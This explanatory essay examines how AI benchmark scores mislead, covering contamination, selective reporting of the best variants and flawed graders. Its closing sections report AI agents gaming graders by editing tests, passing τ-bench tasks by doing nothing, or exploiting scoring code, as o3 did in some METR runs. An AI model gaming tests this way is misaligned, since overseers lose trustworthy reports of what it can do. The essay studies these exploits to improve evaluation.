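Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the benchmark's own questions, training it on similar ones, or improving abilities it also uses for other work. People often call all three "training on the test", but they have different implications for capability. A memorised answer doesn't show that the model can solve a new problem. Practice with a format and subject gives the model a real but narrow capability, so its score also rises on new questions of the same kind. If the learning carries over more widely, scores on related tests rise too.

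In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) produced all three patterns with one small model, Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. The researchers trained it on half of a benchmark's questions, either copied exactly or rewritten to keep the same underlying problem, and then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives the change in the model's scores in percentage points.

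| Extra training | Practised half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies from MBPP (short Python problems) | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| Rewritten questions from MuSR (reasoning about stories) | +19.8 | +20.2 | +1.0 |
| Rewritten questions from MBPP | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

Training on the exact copies mostly helped Olmo 3 with those particular problems, while training on the rewritten ones seems to have made it better at short Python problems in general. The MuSR training helped with MuSR and apparently nothing else. That result is not clear-cut, because the related benchmark was so hard for Olmo 3 that it scored barely above random guessing both before and after. The scores also have errors of several points, so the fall of 6.1 points may be noise.

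### Detecting memorised questions

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduces a tool for such searches. In one public collection of web text, the tool flagged as contaminated 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Developers run similar searches to remove test questions before training, but most of these searches match strings of words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's training data and found equivalents of every MBPP problem and of 76% of a set of problems from the programming site CodeForces. Together, the standard filters they tried would have removed only 0.6% of the MBPP equivalents and 10.9% of the CodeForces ones. Exact copies can get through too. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark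 of logic puzzles, until the developers corrected the mistake.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions, looking for similar meaning as well as similar wording. Such a check is practical for a small training set but much harder for the trillions of words in a large model's training data.

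Most leading developers don't release their training data, as *Test of Time* (2025) points out, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. They can hide one of the options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden option more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. But the models sometimes guessed correctly on the new questions too, perhaps because the other options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

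Outsiders can also reword a benchmark's questions. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a logic benchmark, such as "animal" with "angel". The small model Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the new version, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Outsiders can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single method catches every type of contamination.

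Contamination can also mislead researchers about how to train models. Some studies found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the rewards in training were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that these gains appeared mainly on public benchmarks and seldom in other models, such as Llama. It concludes that Qwen2.5's training data probably included the benchmarks, and proposes testing such training methods on newly generated arithmetic problems.

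### Retests on new questions

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on familiar questions by writing new ones to the same specification. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 1,205 new problems, without using AI, to match GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They called the new set GSM1k. When other people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

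| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Several families of small models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

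Simple arithmetic may explain part of the difference between strong and weak models. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the questions and would otherwise solve a share p of them. Memorisation then raises its score by:

gain = c(1 − p)

If c is 25%, a model that could solve 40% of the problems anyway gains 15 points, while one that could solve 93% gains less than 2. GPT-4o's tiny drop therefore shows that its score was about right, but not that OpenAI had kept GSM8K out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a drop, because they doubt that the company had cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

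Memorisation probably doesn't fully explain the drops. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they have seen before, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the GSM8K questions. Models that gave the questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a reward model, which may have passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems without containing the questions.

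In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps on AIME, an American mathematics competition. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human competitors' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems developers are less likely to have included in training data.

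### When the ranking survives

A lower score on new questions can also mean that the new questions are harder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues investigated this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs identify what is in a photograph, and researchers had been tuning their programs against the same test images for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, using the original labelling instructions.

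Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the programs hardly changed. A straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A 10-point lead on the old test therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new one. Later programs lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted them to the old images. The best program fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while the much earlier AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest photographs they had collected.

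This is good evidence against assuming that progress on a heavily used benchmark is an illusion. A benchmark can overstate how well programs will do on new data and still rank them correctly. But the ImageNet programs learned from a separate set of images, whereas language models may have trained on the test itself, some more than others. Math-Shepherd beat Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 7 on GSM1k.

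### The cost of secret and new questions

Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising it, but secret tests are expensive. GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per question. Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions in dozens of subjects, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributors. Outsiders also can't check a secret test's questions or marking, and Balunovic and colleagues complain that the makers of some private benchmarks have given access to certain organisations and not others. The questions can still leak, because an evaluator usually has to send them to a commercial developer's computers to test its model. Zhang and colleagues kept a few questions in reserve in case this happened.

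Questions from new competitions are free, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. Balunovic and colleagues tested models within hours or days of each competition, before developers had time to train on the questions. But suitable competitions are rare, and the seven they used contained only 162 problems. They report a margin of ±2.4 points for GPT-5's average score on four competitions, but they treat four attempts at each of 130 problems as 520 independent answers. If a model's attempts at a problem always had the same result, the margin would be ±4.9 points.

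A new question may also resemble an old one. Balunovic and colleagues found that problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025 were already online. Questions are also new only to models that existed before they were published. GPT-5 solved 91.3% of the problems in those four competitions, but OpenAI released it months after they took place.

### Giving every model the same practice

A developer can train a model on questions similar to those in a test, even if the test is secret or its questions are new. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates why this matters with two models, one that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K and one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second may only have to complete a familiar pattern.

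Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They tested this on 56 models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to add more test-like material to their training data. They described each model's score with the formula:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computing used in the main stage of training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older ones at the same C. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

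Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead became small and statistically insignificant. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the rankings, and one moved by 21.

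A further experiment suggests that the newer models hadn't simply memorised MMLU. They had no significant lead on two other benchmarks, which score a model by the answer text to which it assigns the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. They were better at the format but didn't necessarily know more.

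For MMLU, this is a strong reason to discount the newer models' lead, since choosing the right letter has little value outside tests. The case is weaker for GSM8K, because the benchmark is meant to measure skill at solving word problems. Giving a model 600,000 practice problems is closer to teaching it that skill than to eliciting a skill it already has, and anyone using an older model without that training would get worse answers. The original scores are a better guide for choosing a model to use as it is, while the adjusted scores are more useful for deciding which model to train further or judging whether developers have found better ways to use computing power.

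Equal practice also requires the evaluator to pay for extra training, find suitable material and have a way to retrain each model, which commercial developers may not offer. The evaluator may be unable to match material that a developer bought privately. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) nevertheless recommend making equal practice a standard part of benchmarking, because models' unequal preparation may explain why similar benchmarks rank them so differently.

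### Practice questions for sale

Developers can now buy training tasks that closely resemble well-known benchmarks. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises programming tasks that are "Compatible with SWE-bench out of the box" and reports gains on public benchmarks. Turing's *HLE++* offers 5,000 problems designed as a harder successor to Humanity's Last Exam, delivered in 24 to 48 hours. Turing's *Agentic Environments* labels the company's simulated workplaces with the names of the benchmarks they resemble, such as OSWorld. Epoch AI also describes a market for tasks in which a model must fix a bug so that the tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified.

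These advertisements show that the material is on sale, but not which developers buy it or how much it helps. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* mentions reports that AI companies pay experts huge sums for training examples aimed at Humanity's Last Exam, but gives no source. Experts also write material with no particular benchmark in mind. In The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, one expert describes writing linguistics tasks that OpenAI's models couldn't do. He could come up with three or four a week for o3, but only one or two for GPT-5.

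A contamination search would find nothing wrong with most of this material. Turing describes its problems as completely original, but they could still prepare a model very well for the exam they imitate. Practice problems can also be generated automatically. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such problems in physics to raise a Qwen model's score on OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark from 61% to 72%. That gain could reflect better physics or more familiarity with this kind of question, and the score alone doesn't show which.

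As an independent check, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, one where the model already scores well above chance. This takes little effort, but it works only while nobody is selling practice material for the second benchmark too.

### Problems with no published answer

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 problems from specialists in theoretical physics whose answers had not been published, so models couldn't simply recall them. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access, at about $2.30 each, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with the web and 25 without. Each model had only one run, so Astra's three-problem lead over Opus may be due to chance.

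Many of the problems are variations on published calculations, and copying the published version gives the wrong answer. One is based on a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime but asks about four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, another open model, failed it because they used the paper's formulas without adapting them. Astra disagreed with the experts' answers to several problems, and the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. A leaked answer key would have led Astra to the wrong answers in those cases. Leaks remain possible for other problems, because some of the experts used AI tools to help solve them.

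The models did rely on recall for their methods. Many of the problems require formulas from the research literature, yet most models did nearly as well without web access, so they must have memorised a good deal of physics. A physicist who knows the literature has the same advantage.

The problems still cover only a narrow part of a physicist's work. Each has an answer that a computer can check, and solving it takes known techniques rather than a new theory. Before physicists reach such a calculation, they have to choose a question worth asking and make it precise. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience, which they can't quantify, AI agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. The test is also hard to reuse, because Chandra and colleagues have published all 50 problems and a solution to one has since appeared.

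An AI system can't solve an open problem by recalling a published solution, because none exists. Chandra and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example that AI agents have solved. In September 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer can check a proof without an answer key.

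Open problems are still a small and unusual sample of work. Mathematicians had stated this one precisely long before any AI system tried it, and few jobs come with such exact instructions or such a reliable way to check the result. One success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and we learn little from a failure when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Each problem can also be used only once. Success in one field may not extend even to a neighbouring one. Chandra and colleagues note that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although the best of them could do nearly every calculation in the test.

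## Reporting the best result and exploiting the grader

A model's score can also rise without any training for the test and without the model becoming more capable. A developer can run many tests and publish only the best result, or the model can get credit from the grader for work it hasn't done.

### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each of them once. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations too high:

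1.54 × 2 ≈ 3.1 points

The developer will report about 73%, although no variant has a true score above 70%. Errors of this size are realistic. Ten runs of one model on SWE-bench Verified had a 6-point spread, which a standard deviation of 2 points would also produce.

The first few extra tries inflate the best score the most. With the same error, the best of two variants looks 1.1 points too good, the best of 27 looks 4 points too good and the best of 100 looks 5. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter compares the practice to running an experiment with 1,000 random seeds and reporting only the best result.

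Real variants differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually helps somewhat. If the variants' true success rates also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer of ten will look about 4.4 points better than the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real. The developer is right to release that variant but should test it again on new questions, because its original score is about 2 points too high.

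### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores, on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

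*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested several unreleased model variants under false names and published the score of only one. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the site. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

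Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result because each score has an error. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the margin of error, which is true, but errors of that size still inflate the best score. The margins were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high.

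The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation does little to settle it, because one passage of their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another reports a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

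New votes remove the luck from a model's score, as long as the ranked model stays the same, but a company can advertise the score before those votes arrive. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can submit variants if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy was unclear about this.

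More votes can't correct for a model that has learned to please Arena's voters in particular. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

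### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

A developer can promote a model with a high score that a different version earned. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison quotes, claimed an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. The version that people could download ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when LMArena tested it, and most of those models had been available for some time. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found the downloadable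 version in 32nd place.

Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports.

The score of 1417 may have accurately measured the experimental version's popularity, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about the downloadable model.

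### Choosing which benchmarks to mention

A developer can also report results selectively without testing extra variants. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks. Each will probably come first on about ten, so each developer can publish accurate scores for only the benchmarks its model won.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases and 38.5% in only one release. Very few, such as GPQA Diamond, were widely used. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on the story they wanted to tell.

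Baack and colleagues conclude that the highlighted benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement. Their figures show that it is hard to compare models across companies, but they don't show how much of that difficulty comes from cherry-picking, since a company with an unusual product may need an unusual test. To detect cherry-picking, outsiders would have to know which benchmarks a developer ran but didn't report.

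Even on a single benchmark, developers can choose between settings that produce different scores. The Decoder describes an Epoch AI study in which the same model's results varied between 74% and 80% depending on the configuration. Developers don't always take advantage of this. When Epoch AI compared companies' own GPQA Diamond scores with its measurements, Google had reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, while Mistral's figure for one of its models was 2.7 points lower than Epoch AI's. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

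### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed the figures for five benchmarks in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. OpenAI had published it shortly after 2 p.m., withdrawn it and put it back, and the copy from 5:20 p.m. had the new figures.

| Result in OpenAI's post | First version | Later that day | By the evening of 4 September |
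|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI also raised Astra's coding score from 57.7% to 57.9% and raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical benchmark by 1.5 and 1.9 points.

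TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports Forlini's findings accurately but adds that the pattern runs mostly one way. The changes that lasted don't clearly show this. The lower score for Fable 5.1 in mathematics made Astra look better, but the higher scores for Anthropic's models in medicine and for Sol in hacking made Astra's lead look smaller. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered whether the company had rerun tests until the numbers improved. OpenAI didn't publish the individual runs, so the changes fit either explanation.

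The post's disclaimer that OpenAI reports the maximum score at any level of reasoning effort matters more than any of these edits. Reporting the maximum is a sensible way to estimate what the model can do under suitable conditions if more effort really helps. But if five effort levels work equally well and each score has an error of 2 points, the maximum will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Readers can also compare results from different set-ups by mistake. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a score for Sol from a different harness.

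### Limits, repeated runs and hidden answers

Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish the score of every variant it tests, with no option to withdraw any, and cap private tests at perhaps three variants per company at a time. With an error of 2 points, the best of three equally good variants scores only 1.7 points too high on average. Publishing every score would help even without a cap, because readers who know that the winner was the best of ten can allow for the inflated score.

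Averaging repeated runs reduces random error. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average with its standard error. If a single run has a random error of 2 points, the average of 16 has an error of 0.5, and the best score among ten equally good variants is typically less than 1 point too high. Developers could also fix the model version, harness, effort level and number of runs before testing. They could explain any later change to a published figure, as Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on AI data and evaluation, suggested to Forlini.

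These rules don't stop developers from learning about a hidden test through its scores. Imagine a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows none of the answers but may submit 100 answer sheets. She fills them in at random, and whenever a sheet scores below 50%, she reverses all its answers. She then combines the 100 sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, although she would still get about 50% on new questions. Her best random sheet would have scored about 54%.

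In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the same entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a previous best of 50% and a margin of 3 points, only about 3% of the random sheets would produce a new number, so the cheat would learn almost nothing. The Ladder also hides small improvements from honest entrants.

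The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and colleagues published the same year, allows more feedback. Developers have a set of practice questions, and the operator keeps a secret set of the same kind. When a developer submits a model, the operator compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the operator reports only the practice score, which the developer could have worked out alone. If they are far apart, the operator reports the secret score with some random noise added, but can do this only a limited number of times. Developers whose models do about equally well on both sets can therefore use the test many times without learning much about the secret questions.

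Both methods require an independent operator who keeps the answers secret, so they can't help when a developer tests its own model on a public benchmark. Most benchmarks may also have a milder problem than the one these methods guard against. The ranking of programs on ImageNet, for example, survived almost a decade of tuning against the same photographs. Hardt, who has since written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

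### Graders that mark answers wrongly

A perfectly honest test can still give a wrong score if the grader makes mistakes. Let p be the true success rate, r the share of right answers that the grader rejects and a the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The expected score is:

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

With r = 0.1 and a = 0.05, a model that succeeds 50% of the time scores 47.5%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 81.5%. The stronger model loses more because it has more correct answers for the grader to reject. A benchmark whose grader errors are tolerable for weaker models can therefore become a poor measure as models improve.

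This happened to SWE-bench Verified. Before OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, the company examined 138 tasks, out of 500, that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a program read Python's type hints, but the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from an edit that fixed three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

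If none of these 82 tasks were solvable from the description, an honest model could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The true ceiling is uncertain, since OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible and didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently. But the audit makes it likely that the remaining failures had as much to do with the tests as with the models. The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of its tasks had errors.

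The bad tests also rewarded memorisation, because a model that had memorised the original fix could pass a test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks.

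Answer keys for multiple-choice questions contain errors too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to find them. Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared the answers of 12 models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the cases the researchers resolved. The errors affect only 1.2% of the questions, but that is enough to matter when the leading models' scores are a point apart. The method misses any error that the models share with the key.

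### Passing without doing the task

Other wrong passes occur because an agent meets the grader's conditions without doing what the task asks, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it might edit the tests that are supposed to check its code. Better task descriptions won't prevent this, because the agent may already understand the task.

Many benchmarks make it easy to exploit the grader. ddkang's post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that 7 out of 10 popular agent benchmarks contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. The same researchers' slides, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe two shortcuts in τ-bench, a test of customer service. An agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing and others by listing every possible answer.

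*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to look for such weaknesses. It found 219 flaws in 10 popular benchmarks of programming, web browsing and computer use. On most of the benchmarks, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task.

BenchJack searched for ways to cheat, so its results show that the benchmarks are vulnerable, not that published scores came from cheating. They are still a reason to doubt a high score that nobody has inspected, since the paper notes that leading models have exploited graders without any special training on the benchmark. Developers also make such exploits more likely when they select the highest-scoring of many variants, because a variant that exploits the grader has an advantage over one that does the work.

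How often models do this depends heavily on the test. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see the code that calculated its score. o3 is long out of date, so neither figure is a safe guide to current models. In October 2026, Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that one of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, had found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark.

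An evaluator who finds exploits has to decide how to count them. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and 40 of those passes are exploits. A customer who wants the work done should count them as failures, which lowers the score from 80% to 72%. Someone interested in the model's capability could discard them, as Harding and Sharadin propose for answers that weren't attempts at the task. That gives 360 out of 460, or 78%. This figure is probably too high, because a model gains more from exploiting the grader on tasks it can't do.

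### What it costs to check

Inspecting a random sample of passes takes much less time than inspecting all of them, but it is less precise. If a reviewer reads 50 of the 400 passes and finds 5 exploits, the best estimate is that 10% of the passes are invalid. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, so the corrected score could be between 63% and 77%. Even if the reviewer found no exploits among the 50, the true rate could still be about 6%.

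Checking the benchmark itself takes more work. OpenAI paid for about 5,100 reviews to build SWE-bench Verified. The 2026 audit needed at least 828 more reviews for only 138 tasks, and it found flaws that the original reviewers had missed. If each review took half an hour, the audit would have taken more than 400 hours of engineers' time.

Software can do some of this. BenchJack also repairs the weaknesses it finds and then attacks the repaired benchmark. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of tasks it could exploit from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, it removed every exploit it could find on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. But it can't rule out exploits it didn't find, and it is most likely to miss those that stronger models would use. Replacing human reviewers with an AI judge is also risky, as with the judge that passed far too many freelance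 projects.

If someone publishes an audit of a benchmark, its users don't each have to do their own. Epoch AI began publishing audits in October 2026 with its Benchmark Reviews, which classify a benchmark as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information for a verdict. It rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed. The batch that Mantell and Stewart announced on 23 October had one verified benchmark, three flawed ones, and four with too little information to judge. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, and Epoch AI may not have picked them at random. The missing information is the easiest problem to fix, because the people who made those four benchmarks could publish it.
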